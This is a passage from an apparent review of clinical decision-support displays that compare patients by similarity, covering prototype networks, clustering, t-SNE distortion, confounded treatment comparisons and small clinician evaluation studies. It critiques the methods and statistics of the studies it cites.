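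Patients have different numbers of visits, so a simple point-by-point distance doesn't work. Trottet and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which allows one point on a path to match several points on another. For example, the severity scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 2, 3 have a distance of zero, because both 1s in the longer series match the single 1 in the shorter. However, the method can also make a fast decline look the same as a slow one.

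The display draws the patient's predicted path on a two-dimensional map, next to the paths of the three most similar patients. Other panels show how those patients' test results and organ involvement changed over time. The software finds the neighbours in the full latent space rather than on the map, where flattening can distort distances. It shows them for comparison and doesn't use them to predict the patient's course. It does use similarity to determine the patient's disease subtype, by assigning each path to the nearest of five clusters. One cluster combines limited skin severity with a high risk of lung and heart complications, which doctors could overlook if they classified patients by their skin.

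Trottet and colleagues did not report having clinicians evaluate the display. They proposed a "silent prospective evaluation" as a possible next step. In a silent evaluation, software usually runs during routine care without clinicians seeing its output, so it can test the predictions but not the display's effect on clinicians.

*Leveraging Digital Twins for Stratification of Patients with Breast Cancer* (Heudel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a map of patients to compare treatments for women aged 70 or over with early breast cancer, a group that clinical trials often leave out. The tool uses nine features, including age, tumour size, lymph node involvement and haemoglobin, to place each woman in a three-dimensional space with six clusters, coloured by mortality. To estimate the benefit of chemotherapy for a new patient, the tool finds the 15 nearest women who had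 chemotherapy and the 15 nearest who did not, and draws a survival curve for each set.

The tool also checks whether the two sets occupy the same part of the map, a useful safeguard that the other displays lack. In one of three published examples they did not, and Heudel and colleagues warned that the curves should be interpreted cautiously. The check covers only the features that determine a woman's position on the map, so two sets that pass it can still differ in general fitness, which can influence both the decision to give chemotherapy and survival.

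Only 149 of the original 1,229 women had chemotherapy. At the same rate, about 56 of the 466 women on the map would have had it, and the "nearest" 15 would be more than a quarter of them. The map also leaves out 327 women used as a reference group to calibrate the algorithm. They were half of the women in the sample who had survived for five years without a relapse. This implies that women who died or relapsed make up about 30% of the map but only 18% of the full sample of 793. Survival curves drawn from the map would then look too pessimistic, and Heudel and colleagues do not describe a correction.

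They report an AUC of 0.81 for predicting five-year mortality, but it comes from a separate random forest they used to test the nine features, so it does not measure the map's accuracy. They had not yet validated the tool on patients from another hospital and reported no evaluation by clinicians.

### Matching part of a patient's record

All of these systems compare whole patients, although a doctor may care more about a particular combination of findings. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) presents MEDIC, a neural network that compares parts of patients' medical records. MEDIC first sorts each test result into one of three ranges, whose boundaries it learns during training. It then forms small combinations of features, converts each into a position in a latent space, and measures its distance to each of a set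 of prototype parts. For each prototype part, it keeps only the distance to the patient's closest combination. A single layer of weights turns these distances into a prediction, much as in the handwritten-digit network.

Near the end of training, MEDIC replaces each learned prototype with the closest part of a real patient's record. The DPNN does not guarantee that its prototypes come from actual cases. In a dataset on cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), MEDIC found 14 distinct prototype parts. Some of the boundaries it learned were close to those doctors use. For albumin, a blood protein, its boundary was 3.7 g/dL, compared with the standard lower limit of 3.5.

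Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the explanation with a patient whom MEDIC classified as likely to die. The most similar prototype part, with a similarity of 0.864, has seven conditions:

| Condition in the prototype part | The patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,152 days since registration | 1,217 | Yes |
| Drug use recorded | Yes | Yes |
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver | No |
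| Bilirubin from 0.79 to 3.43 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Alkaline phosphatase below 3,668 | 728 | Yes |
| SGOT (a liver enzyme) from 80 to 144 | 71 | No |
| Triglycerides of 172 or more | 125 | No |

The patient fails three of the seven conditions if the alkaline phosphatase limit is 3,668, as in the paper's list of ranges. The example gives the limit as 366, apparently a misprint, and with that limit the patient would fail four. The next prototype part has a similarity of 0.846, and the patient fails three of its four conditions.

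These scores are possible because MEDIC measures similarity between latent positions instead of counting the conditions a patient meets. The closest part of the patient's record may not contain the same features as the prototype part. A doctor who read the list as a description of the patient would wrongly conclude that the liver was not enlarged. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves name the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the classification. Their example also omits the final weights, so a reader can't tell whether resembling a given part made the prediction of death more or less likely.

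MEDIC's accuracy was similar to that of standard methods on three small datasets. On the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, it scored 0.689 for cirrhosis, against 0.684 for the best alternative, and 0.737 for diabetes, against 0.745. For chronic kidney disease, MEDIC and two other methods scored a perfect 1. No physicians have evaluated the explanations in a published study, and Karolczak and Stefanowski leave this to future work.

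### Early systems: DICON and CarePre

These displays predate the current generation of neural networks. *Integrating clinicians, knowledge and data* (2010) describes a compact panel of histograms that helped experts interpret groups of patients by showing how each variable differed between the groups. Gotz, Sun and colleagues (2011), in *Visual Cluster Analysis in Support of Clinical Decision Intelligence*, presented DICON, which let clinicians change the groups. Each cluster appeared as an icon made of coloured cells, and a doctor could drag patients out of it or merge it with another. The system then drew histograms comparing the current patient's laboratory results with those of similar patients on different medications. Two former emergency physicians tried DICON for 30 minutes each and liked the drag-and-drop editing, but they needed a lot of explanation of what was inside the icons.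 Cao, Gotz and colleagues (2011), in *DICON*, also ran a controlled experiment with 30 students, who compared icons of artificial data and made no clinical decisions.

*CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shows similar patients beside the output of a deep learning model. The model predicts future diagnoses from a patient's medical history, and the doctor can compare its predictions with what happened to similar patients. The doctor can also add or delete events in the history to see how the prediction changes. Two senior physicians helped refine the design through eight versions. Jin and colleagues evaluated the system through case studies and interviews with three senior physicians, but did not run a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without it.

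## What distances and distributions can hide

A similarity chart can be calculated correctly and still mislead the clinician who reads it. It may measure similarity differently from the model, or make a patient look close to a group that is far away. Researchers have studied these problems mainly through mathematics and tests on models, which show what can go wrong but not how often clinicians notice it.

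### Recorded values and latent positions

The DPNN's feature-by-feature chart, which uses recorded values, can disagree with the latent distances that determine a patient's cluster. Suppose two clusters have centres at P = (0, 0) and Q = (3, 3), where the first number is agitation and the second is fatigue. A new patient is at (1, 3). On the recorded values:

distance to P = √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16

distance to Q = √(2² + 0²) = 2

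The patient is nearer to Q. Now suppose that agitation helps the model predict remission much more than fatigue does, so the encoder has learned to multiply agitation by 3 and fatigue by 0.5. P stays at (0, 0), Q moves to (9, 1.5) and the patient moves to (3, 1.5):

distance to P = √(3² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.35

distance to Q = √(6² + 0²) = 6

The nearest centre is now P. A doctor who looked at the recorded values would see a perfect match with Q on fatigue and might look up Q's remission rates, although the model treated the patient as closer to P. Both calculations are correct, but the model used the second.

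A real encoder is harder to check because it mixes features as well as stretching them. The DPNN's supplementary chart of latent distances avoids the mismatch, but it doesn't show which symptoms made the patient close to a prototype. In *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026) recovered some of this information. They clustered the latent positions of intensive care patients with sepsis, then used Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the positions in each cluster.

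In the cluster with the highest mortality, weight was missing from 19.6% of records, compared with 4.6% overall, and platelet counts were low. In a table of averages, both would look typical of the cluster. The attributions indicated that the low platelet counts had a large effect on the latent positions and the missing weights had little. A similar analysis of the DPNN could show doctors which of the visible differences between clusters affect where the encoder places patients. These attributions are averages over a cluster, however, and may not hold for every patient in it.

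### What a network treats as similar

A chart of the model's own distances has a different weakness. The network may treat two cases as similar when a person would not. Most research on this uses images, because people can easily judge whether two pictures look alike.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing small patches of it with prototype patches from its training images. They trained it on photographs of birds, then altered some test photographs too slightly for a person to see. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score. It still identified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would have missed the problem.

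In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of half the species, as might happen by accident when images come from different sources. For these species, the network gave compressed test pictures high similarity scores with the prototypes, but the scores fell sharply for uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, and its explanations did not reveal this. The researchers warn that such flaws are harder to spot in medical images than in pictures of birds. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

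*Deep Prototype Learning* gives medical examples of misleading cues, including text markers on X-rays and coloured patches in photographs of skin. Developers can restrict prototypes to areas that an expert has outlined, or inspect the prototypes and disable bad ones. Both remedies take experts' time, and it is still unclear whether outlining a few images would be enough.

*HIVE* (2021) compared people's ratings of similarity with models' scores. Participants recruited online rated how similar bird pictures were to the prototypes that a network had matched to them. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the scores from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and no significant relationship with those from ProtoPNet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the method because people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities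 on a fine scale, and because the participants did not see the network's similarity scores. Noisy ratings could therefore explain some of the low correlation, but probably not all of it, since *This looks like what?* (2025) shows a case in which ProtoTree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite unlike the bird.

In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated how specific each ProtoPNet prototype was to benign or malignant cases, and found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the quality of an explanation can depend on which class the model predicts.

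A prototype can also resemble one class but count towards another. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One of its prototypes was clearly a zero, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet the network's final layer associated this prototype with "other digits" with a probability of 66%, so a user who saw only the picture would have misunderstood its role.

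Clinicians cannot check a prototype patient at a glance as they would a picture. While tuning the DPNN, Benrimoh and colleagues examined its prototypes with psychiatrists to judge how interpretable and clinically useful they were. This was sensible, but it means that the clinical plausibility of the final clusters is not independent evidence for them. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) proposes showing several examples of each prototype so that users can see what the examples have in common. The DPNN's clusters have a similar advantage because they describe each prototype through the real patients nearest to it.

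### The nearest cluster may be far away

The 58-year-old in the earlier scaling example was 23, 10 and 8 years from the average ages of clusters A, B and C. A 90-year-old is 55, 42 and 40 years from the same averages. The table shows both patients' closeness scores under the three scaling methods:

| Scaling method | Aged 58: A, B, C | Aged 90: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max across the three clusters | 0, 0.87, 1 | 0, 0.87, 1 |
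| Divide by the largest of the three distances | 0, 0.57, 0.65 | 0, 0.24, 0.27 |
| Divide by the age range of 75 years | 0.69, 0.87, 0.89 | 0.27, 0.44, 0.47 |

With min–max scaling, the two patients get identical charts. Every patient aged 50 or over gets this chart, because each extra year of age adds one year to all three distances and min–max scaling depends only on the differences between them. The 90-year-old appears to match cluster C perfectly despite being 40 years older than its average member. With only two clusters, the nearer one would always score 1 and the other 0, even if the distances were 4.00 and 4.01.

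Dividing the distance by a fixed number, such as the age range, keeps the difference between the patients visible. So does expressing the distance in standard deviations of the cluster. If ages in cluster C had a standard deviation of 14 years, the 58-year-old would be 0.6 standard deviations from the average and the 90-year-old 2.9. Benrimoh and colleagues' chart may hide such differences, depending on how they scaled it.

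Assigning patients to clusters creates the same problem. Some cluster is always nearest, so a rule that assigns everyone to the nearest cluster will place even a patient who is unlike anyone in the training data. The DPNN assigns patients this way.

### Weights, duplicates and gaps

Closeness also depends on choices that the chart rarely shows, such as the distance formula. Suppose one past patient differs from the new patient by 3 points on one feature, and another differs by 1 point on each of four features. Euclidean distance gives 3 and 2, so the second patient is closer. Manhattan distance, which adds the differences without squaring them, gives 3 and 4, so the first patient is closer.

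There is no standard way to measure the distance between patients or to decide how many to retrieve. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* describes a model that finds similar past patients for someone considering spinal surgery. Its developers used a weighted Manhattan distance and chose to retrieve 50 patients after discussions between computer scientists and surgeons. The Singapore model for diabetes and related conditions used a weighted Euclidean distance and ten patients. Both choices are defensible, but a doctor who entered the same patient into two such systems could be shown different past patients and different success rates.

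Near-duplicate features can also change which cluster centre is nearest to a patient. The DPNN's 19 features include a graded score for guilt, a yes-or-no version of it and another yes-or-no item for excessive guilt. Suppose a patient differs from one centre only on agitation, by 2 points, and from another only on guilt, by 1.5 points. The second centre is nearer. If the data contained three identical copies of the guilt score, the distance to the second centre would be √(3 × 1.5²) ≈ 2.6, and the first centre would be nearer. An encoder can learn to discount repeated information, but a chart based on recorded values would still show it several times.

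Mahalanobis distance corrects for features that rise and fall together. For example, two symptoms might have a correlation of 0.9, with both measured in standard deviations. A patient who is one standard deviation above average on both is then 1.41 from the average by Euclidean distance but 1.03 by Mahalanobis distance, so the two symptoms count as roughly one. In *Measuring Patient Similarity on Multiple Diseases by Joint Learning*, Mahalanobis distance classified patients better than Euclidean distance, and a measure learned by a neural network did better still. However, a learned measure is harder to explain to a doctor.

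Another approach builds clinical knowledge into the measure. *Using Domain Knowledge and Data-Driven Insights for Patient Similarity Analytics* sorts each value into a range from clinical guidelines and scores how similar two patients' ranges are. This gives differences a medical meaning, but it exaggerates small differences near a boundary. If a guideline sets a limit at 140, blood pressures of 139 and 141 fall into different ranges, while 141 and 155 might share one.

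A chart can also hide which values were estimated. Benrimoh and colleagues filled in each missing answer with the average of several estimates made from the other data. If the estimates for one symptom were 2, 5 and 8, the patient would get a score of 5, which would look as certain on the chart as a recorded 5. A display could mark estimated values or show their range.

Developers can also ask clinicians whether the matches make sense. In *Evaluation of data processing pipelines on real-world electronic health records data*, researchers picked 125 patients at random and found the best match for each under several ways of processing the records. Two respiratory consultants ranked the matches independently, without knowing which method had produced them. This tests whether the matches look right to specialists, but not whether similar patients respond alike to treatment.

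### Overlapping groups and combinations of features

A cluster's name and colour can suggest a clear boundary where the data have none. Benrimoh and colleagues analysed how the depression features varied together and found that the data did not separate easily into groups. Clusters A and C did not differ significantly on sadness, worthlessness or guilt. A patient halfway between two clusters may move from one to the other because of a small change in a questionnaire answer.

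Histograms show some of this overlap. If agitation scores in two clusters followed bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart, the curves would overlap by about 80%. One patient's agitation score would then be weak evidence of which cluster the patient belonged to.

A histogram of one feature at a time cannot show how features combine. For example, one group of 100 patients might have 50 with both severe agitation and severe fatigue and 50 with neither, while a second group of 100 has 50 with only severe agitation and 50 with only severe fatigue. The two groups' histograms would be identical, because each group has 50 agitated and 50 fatigued patients. Yet anyone who looked at the two symptoms together could place every patient in the correct group.

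A chart can also hide an unusual patient this way. Suppose a patient is one standard deviation above average on one of the two symptoms with a correlation of 0.9, and one below on the other. Each value is ordinary, so its marker would sit well within its histogram. But the combination has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, and if the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one patient in 22,000 would be that far from the average.

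Guilt may be a feature that matters in combination with others. It did not differ significantly between the three depression clusters, but it appeared near the top of 34% of the decision trees that Benrimoh and colleagues trained to reproduce the clusters. Differences between the repeated runs could also explain this. The researchers suggest that a clinician could follow a patient's path through such a tree, which combines features, but they warn that the trees are imperfect.

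### Distortion in t-SNE and UMAP maps

Maps that show each patient as a point use all the features at once, so they can reflect combinations of features, but no flat map can preserve all the distances between patients who differ on dozens of features. t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing such maps, are designed mainly to keep each point near its closest neighbours.

t-SNE starts by converting distances into shares. For patient *i*, the share that goes to patient *j* is:

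share = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

Here *d* is the distance between two patients, *σ*ᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the sum covers every patient except *i*. The method then places points on the map so that their shares, calculated with a different formula, match these as closely as possible.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change the map. t-SNE calculates each similarity between patients as a fraction, and the addition multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose patients in the same cluster are 1 apart and patients in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. Patients in different clusters are now barely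 farther apart than patients in the same cluster, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map.

The silhouette score measures this loss of separation. For each patient, it compares the average distance to members of the same cluster (*a*) with the average distance to members of the nearest other cluster (*b*):

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart for their size, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues proved that the same is possible for any clustered dataset, so a doctor cannot tell from a t-SNE map how distinct the groups are. They note that ignoring such additions may also help by filtering out random noise from many features.

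Unusual patients are a greater concern in a clinic. Each patient's shares must add up to 1, so even a patient far from everyone else has neighbours, and t-SNE draws that patient near them. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from the rest, however extreme it is in the data. They also tested the method on 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that mostly stood apart from the others. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that shows the directions in which the data vary most, kept most of the frauds separate. For the same reason, the 90-year-old could appear in the middle of a cluster on a t-SNE map.

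In preliminary tests, UMAP had some of the same weaknesses. It drew clear clusters from data that had almost none, and tiny changes in the data produced very different maps. PCA isn't a complete solution either. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that PCA is less suitable than t-SNE or UMAP for identifying clusters. It also found that analysts commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances. A safer design calculates neighbours and distances from the full data and uses the map only as an illustration, as the systemic sclerosis display does when it searches for similar patients.

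### Stability and cut-offs: profiles of hospital falls

Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, tested a rule that leaves some patients out of every group. They used records from 932,102 patients at a German university hospital, 10,443 of whom had fallen during a stay. Their model estimated each patient's probability of falling, with an AUC of 0.95, and raised an alert when that probability was 8% or higher. In the test data it raised 9,139 alerts and identified 1,450 of the 2,164 patients who fell. Staff would have to review about six alerted patients to find one who fell.

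The researchers then grouped patients by their SHAP values instead of their recorded features. Two patients are close together if the same factors raised or lowered their predicted risk by similar amounts, so the distances reflect how the model reached its predictions. K-means clustering sorted 3,016 patients who had fallen, and whom the model had flagged, into nine profiles. Patients in a rehabilitation profile and a cancer treatment profile fell at almost the same rate (13.8% and 13.6%), but different factors had raised their predicted risk. Staff might check mobility in the first group and treatment-related weakness in the second.

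The nine profiles had a silhouette score of only 0.155. A patient with that score is, on average, 18% further from members of the nearest other profile than from members of their own. To test stability, the researchers repeated the clustering on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the original patients with some repeated and others left out. Agreement between groupings, measured by the adjusted Rand index, averaged 0.856, with a 95% interval from 0.687 to 0.965. On this index, 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

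These two results are compatible because an algorithm can divide patients at much the same places every time, even if there are no gaps between the groups. The high agreement shows that the profiles are reproducible, while the low silhouette score shows that many patients are near a border. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues acknowledge that some profiles are closely related and that nine is not the only correct number. Seven profiles were more stable, and eight separated fall rates about as well as nine.

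Across the nine profiles, which were clustered by SHAP values, the share of alerted patients who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0%, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. When the researchers clustered patients by their recorded features instead, using five methods, the gap was 7 to 11 points. Most of the difference comes from two small SHAP profiles with 253 of the 9,139 patients. In the other seven, the rates ranged only from 12.5% to 18.8%, so the wider gap is weaker support for clustering by SHAP values than it appears.

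The comparison also excluded clusters with less than 1% of the patients. One of the five methods put 170 patients into such clusters, and 61 of them (36%) fell. Clustering by recorded features may therefore have found some high-risk groups that the comparison left out.

The software measures a new patient's distance to the nearest profile centroid. It assigns the patient to that profile only if the distance is no greater than the 90th percentile of the original patients' distances from their own centroids. Patients beyond this cut-off remain unassigned, but staff can still see the nearest candidate profiles. The rule assigned 93% of alerted patients. It addresses the problem of the 90-year-old, who would get no confident match if the distance were too great.

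The share of patients assigned to a profile, 93%, depends mainly on the cut-off, so it does not show that the assignments were right. A 95th-percentile rule would have assigned more people without improving the profiles. The rule also cannot detect an uninformative profile. Nearly a fifth of the original 3,016 patients belonged to a profile with such weak SHAP patterns that the researchers recommend looking at each patient's own explanation instead. The published fall rates cover all 9,139 alerted patients, including the 7% whom the rule would leave unassigned.

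Using the profiles on a ward would raise further problems. The main model used information up to a patient's first fall or, for those who did not fall, up to discharge. A separate model restricted to data from the first 24 hours after admission had an AUC of 0.80 and identified only 10% of later falls at the same threshold. Nursing assessments were missing for 76% of patients, mostly because staff had judged them fit enough not to need one, so whether a patient had an assessment helped to predict falls. The study took place at one hospital and did not test whether using the profiles prevents falls.

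Groups can also change from one hospital to another. Hilders and colleagues used the same encoder on sepsis patients in Amsterdam and Boston and found six clusters in each city. Two Amsterdam clusters and one Boston cluster had no clear counterpart. Some clusters matched well, including the one with the most critically ill patients, but 90-day mortality in that cluster was 80.4% in Amsterdam and 42.7% in Boston. A display that used the Amsterdam death rates would have shown doctors in Boston nearly twice the actual mortality for that cluster.

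### Resemblance and treatment effects

In the DPNN's cluster C, 49% of patients recovered on venlafaxine and 15% on mirtazapine. The patients who took the two drugs also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't support choosing venlafaxine over mirtazapine. But a doctor whose patient is closest to cluster C could easily take it as a reason to prescribe venlafaxine.

Many of the mirtazapine patients came from SUN☺D, a Japanese trial in which everyone started on sertraline. After three weeks, the investigators randomly assigned those who had not responded to stay on sertraline, switch to mirtazapine or take both. These mirtazapine patients had already failed to respond to one drug. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made mirtazapine look less effective, but they point out that some other trials also included patients whose earlier treatment had failed.

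The main analysis excluded patients who stayed on sertraline because they were known to have responded poorly. This makes the comparison more uneven, since early non-responders count against mirtazapine but not against sertraline.

This is an example of confounding, in which another difference between the groups affects the outcome and looks like an effect of the treatment. Suppose that two drugs work equally well. On either one, 50% of patients with no earlier treatment failure recover, as do 20% of those whose last drug failed. In one cluster, the patients are distributed like this:

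| | No earlier failure | Last drug failed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 90 patients, 45 recover | 10 patients, 2 recover | 47% |
| Drug Y | 10 patients, 5 recover | 90 patients, 18 recover | 23% |

Drug X appears twice as effective, although each patient would have been equally likely to benefit from either drug. Clustering can prevent this error only if it separates the two kinds of patient, and the DPNN's 19 features did not include earlier treatment failure.

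Recovery rates for the same drug can differ widely between trials. In Benrimoh and colleagues' data, 53% of patients on sertraline recovered in one trial and 31% in another, probably because the second included more people with chronic depression. This 22-point gap is more than twice venlafaxine's 10-point lead over the next drug in cluster C. That lead is also based on comparing patients from different trials, since many of those on venlafaxine came from the trial of older adults.

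Comparisons within a randomised trial are more reliable. Two of the combinations, escitalopram with bupropion and venlafaxine with mirtazapine, came from the same trial, CO-MED, which assigned patients to them at random. Their remission rates differ by one percentage point in clusters A and C. In cluster B, escitalopram with bupropion had the higher rate, 62% to 49%. But CO-MED had 665 patients in three arms, so cluster B probably included about 100 patients per arm. That would give the 13-point difference a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The model also used these patients' outcomes to form the clusters, which can exaggerate differences between treatments.

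The clusters may partly reflect which trial the patients came from. The SUN☺D trial had low remission rates for reasons connected with its design, and almost all its patients were Asian. Ethnicity, a prominent feature in the decision trees, could therefore help the network identify patients from that trial. Benrimoh and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found that patients from different trials overlapped considerably and that Asian patients did not form their own cluster. However, the trials separated more clearly when the check included ethnicity.

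Even when a comparison is fair, doctors have to distinguish a good outlook from a good response to a particular drug. Cluster B had the highest remission rate on seven of the eight treatments, so a patient who resembles it may do well on almost any of them. Benrimoh and colleagues describe their results as associations, not established causes, and recommend comparing them with models trained only on randomised trials. A display could also give the number of patients and the source trial beside each remission rate. A doctor would then see that the 15% for mirtazapine includes people who had not responded to another drug.

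## What clinicians say about similarity displays

Most of the displays described so far have not been tested with clinicians in any published study, but researchers have asked small groups of clinicians about similar ones, mostly using mock-ups, which are pictures of software that doesn't work yet.

### Tables and similarity scores

There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, too many for any doctor to know, so a similar patient from another hospital could suggest a diagnosis. Schaaf, Sedlmayr and colleagues planned software that would find such patients in the records of German university hospitals. For *Visualization of Similar Patients in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2021), they held a two-hour focus group on how to display the results. The participants were six physicians who treat rare diseases and 11 non-physicians with research experience in medical informatics. They discussed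 three mock-ups and rated ten display elements from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Display element | What it shows | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side table | The characteristics of individual patients | 4.35 |
| Criteria selection | A menu for choosing which data count towards similarity | 4.17 |
| Time-series chart | The course of a measurement, such as blood pressure, in two patients | 4.17 |
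| Patient timeline | One patient's symptoms and other events by date | 4.11 |
| Heatmap | Correlations between types of data | 3.44 |
| Ranking glyph | How strongly each criterion affects the overall similarity | 3.18 |
| Similarity plot | Each similar patient's position on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3.06 |
| Pie chart | How data such as symptoms or diagnoses are distributed | 2.93 |
| Treemap | Similar patients as rectangles, larger for a closer match | 2.75 |
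| Sunburst plot | The distribution of diagnoses across all patients | 2.68 |

The similarity plot is the closest to an overall patient-to-cluster display, and the pie chart is the closest to a feature-distribution comparison. Both scored in the lower half. One participant complained that the treemap did not make it easy to see where the similarity lay, and the similarity plot has the same weakness. A doctor can see from a score of 0.8 that two patients are alike but not which symptoms they share, whereas a table lists the symptoms. This can't fully explain the low scores, though, because the ranking glyph also scored poorly even though it showed what contributed to the similarity.

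The averages combine ratings from physicians and a larger number of non-physicians, so they may not reflect what the physicians thought. The similarity plot received 49 points in total and averaged 3.06, which implies 16 raters. If all six physicians had given it a 4 and the other ten raters had averaged 2.5, the published result would be the same.

A study of cancer specialists found a less clear preference. Bossenz, Manuilova and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Visualization of Patient Similarities in cBioPortal to Enhance Decision-Making*, designed a "Similar Patients" tab for cBioPortal, a platform that displays tumour data. They interviewed five experts, including heads of molecular tumour boards at three German university hospitals. These boards are groups of specialists who recommend treatments based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumour, often drawing on what happened to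 similar patients. The experts described how they would use mock-ups of the tab and rated them from 1 to 5. The similarity scores in the mock-ups were hypothetical because the team did not yet have an algorithm to calculate them.

One mock-up was a table of the most similar patients. Another, which Bossenz and colleagues call a radar plot, put the current patient at the centre and each past patient at a distance that reflected their similarity. It works like a patient-to-cluster display, but with individual patients instead of clusters. Both mock-ups scored 4.2 for comprehensibility, but the radar plot scored higher than the table for usability (4.7 versus 4.0) and transparency (4.5 versus 3.8). Bossenz and colleagues still concluded that the experts preferred tables, because the experts doubted that clinicians unfamiliar with the radar plot would find it easy to read.

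With five raters, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.2, so most of these differences are tiny. Five whole-number answers to a single question cannot average 4.7, so either some experts did not answer or the score combines several questions. The comments are more useful than the ratings. The experts wanted to know which factors went into the similarity score and how much weight each had, and participants in the rare-disease focus group asked to set the weights themselves.

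### Ten patients from each cluster

In *Identification, explanation and clinical evaluation of hospital patient subtypes*, Werner, Clark and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to judge the clusters rather than a chart. They used UMAP to map 95,825 admissions to a Bristol hospital by six vital signs, then used an algorithm to find dense regions on the map, which gave five clusters. Two clinicians looked up the records of ten randomly chosen patients from each cluster and described what the patients had in common.

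The clinicians identified reduced consciousness as the main feature of one cluster and different levels of oxygen saturation as the main feature of the other four. A separate computer analysis of what determined the clusters found almost the same features. This agreement shows that the clinicians understood the clusters, but not that the clusters are medically useful. Three of them had average oxygen saturations of 100%, 99% and 98%, with almost no variation within each. The algorithm seems to have separated these patients mainly by one-point differences in oxygen saturation, and nothing in the study suggests that a patient at 98% needs different care from one at 99%.

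In four of the five clusters, the clinicians also found patients who did not match the general pattern. After reading a draft of the paper, they added that the particular patients in their samples had strongly affected which features they considered typical.

The small samples misled the clinicians about mortality. In the full data, 21% of patients in the cluster with reduced consciousness died, but only one of the ten sampled patients did. A random sample of ten from such a group would include no more than one death about 35% of the time. From their samples, the clinicians thought another cluster had the highest mortality, although its actual rate was 4%. A similar-case explanation that shows ten past patients, as the Singapore diabetes model does, could mislead in the same way. Both clinicians belonged to the project team, so outsiders might have been more critical of the clusters.

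### Three simulated consultations with the Aifred tool

The fullest account of clinicians using a depression tool is *Evaluating the Perceived Utility of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Clinical Decision Support System* (Tanguay-Sela, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2021), a study at a simulation centre in Montreal. Eleven psychiatrists and nine family doctors took part, including six residents (doctors in specialist training). Each physician saw three standardised patients, actors trained to present the same case every time. The cases were a man in his eighties with mild depression, a woman in her forties with moderate depression and a woman in her fifties with severe depression. Each consultation lasted ten minutes, and researchers watched through a one-way mirror. Aifred Health funded the study and employed or paid many of its authors.

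The software used an earlier model than the DPNN and had no clusters or similarity charts. It displayed a probability of remission, such as 45%, beside each of seven treatments. A physician who clicked "more" saw the average remission rate in the training data, about 35%, and a list of up to five patient features that had contributed most to the treatment's predicted probability. The list could differ between treatments. A physician could choose a drug without seeing the list.

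Twelve of the 20 physicians agreed at least somewhat that the model was useful for choosing treatments, and 14 considered the probabilities reasonable. Family doctors tended to find it more useful than psychiatrists did. Some physicians paid attention to the size of the gaps between drugs, and one said that a "small difference in percentages is not going to change how I practice". Six asked for more evidence behind the model, especially about its training data. In another questionnaire from the same sessions, 45% said the software had made the consultation less personal or interfered with it.

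The physicians chose one of the model's top two treatments 48% of the time. The study had no control group, so we don't know how often they would have made the same choices without the software. Their trust ratings rose from the first consultation to the third as they became more familiar with the tool. But they had no new evidence that it was accurate, because the patients were actors and nobody could observe whether a prediction came true.

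Benrimoh and colleagues claim that physicians trusted the tool more when the feature list seemed to fit the patient, but the main text of Tanguay-Sela and colleagues' paper offers little support for this. Only four physicians explicitly mentioned trust or faith in the AI. Two trusted it, one was unsure how much to trust the probabilities, and one trusted it less after seeing a listed feature that did not seem predictive.

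### Whether an explanation that fits deserves trust

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that fit matters to clinicians. It reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Twelve of the 14 raised the idea that they trust a tool more when its explanations match their own thinking. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Beside each alert, the prototype displayed two lists of the three main factors behind it, each produced by a different explanation method.

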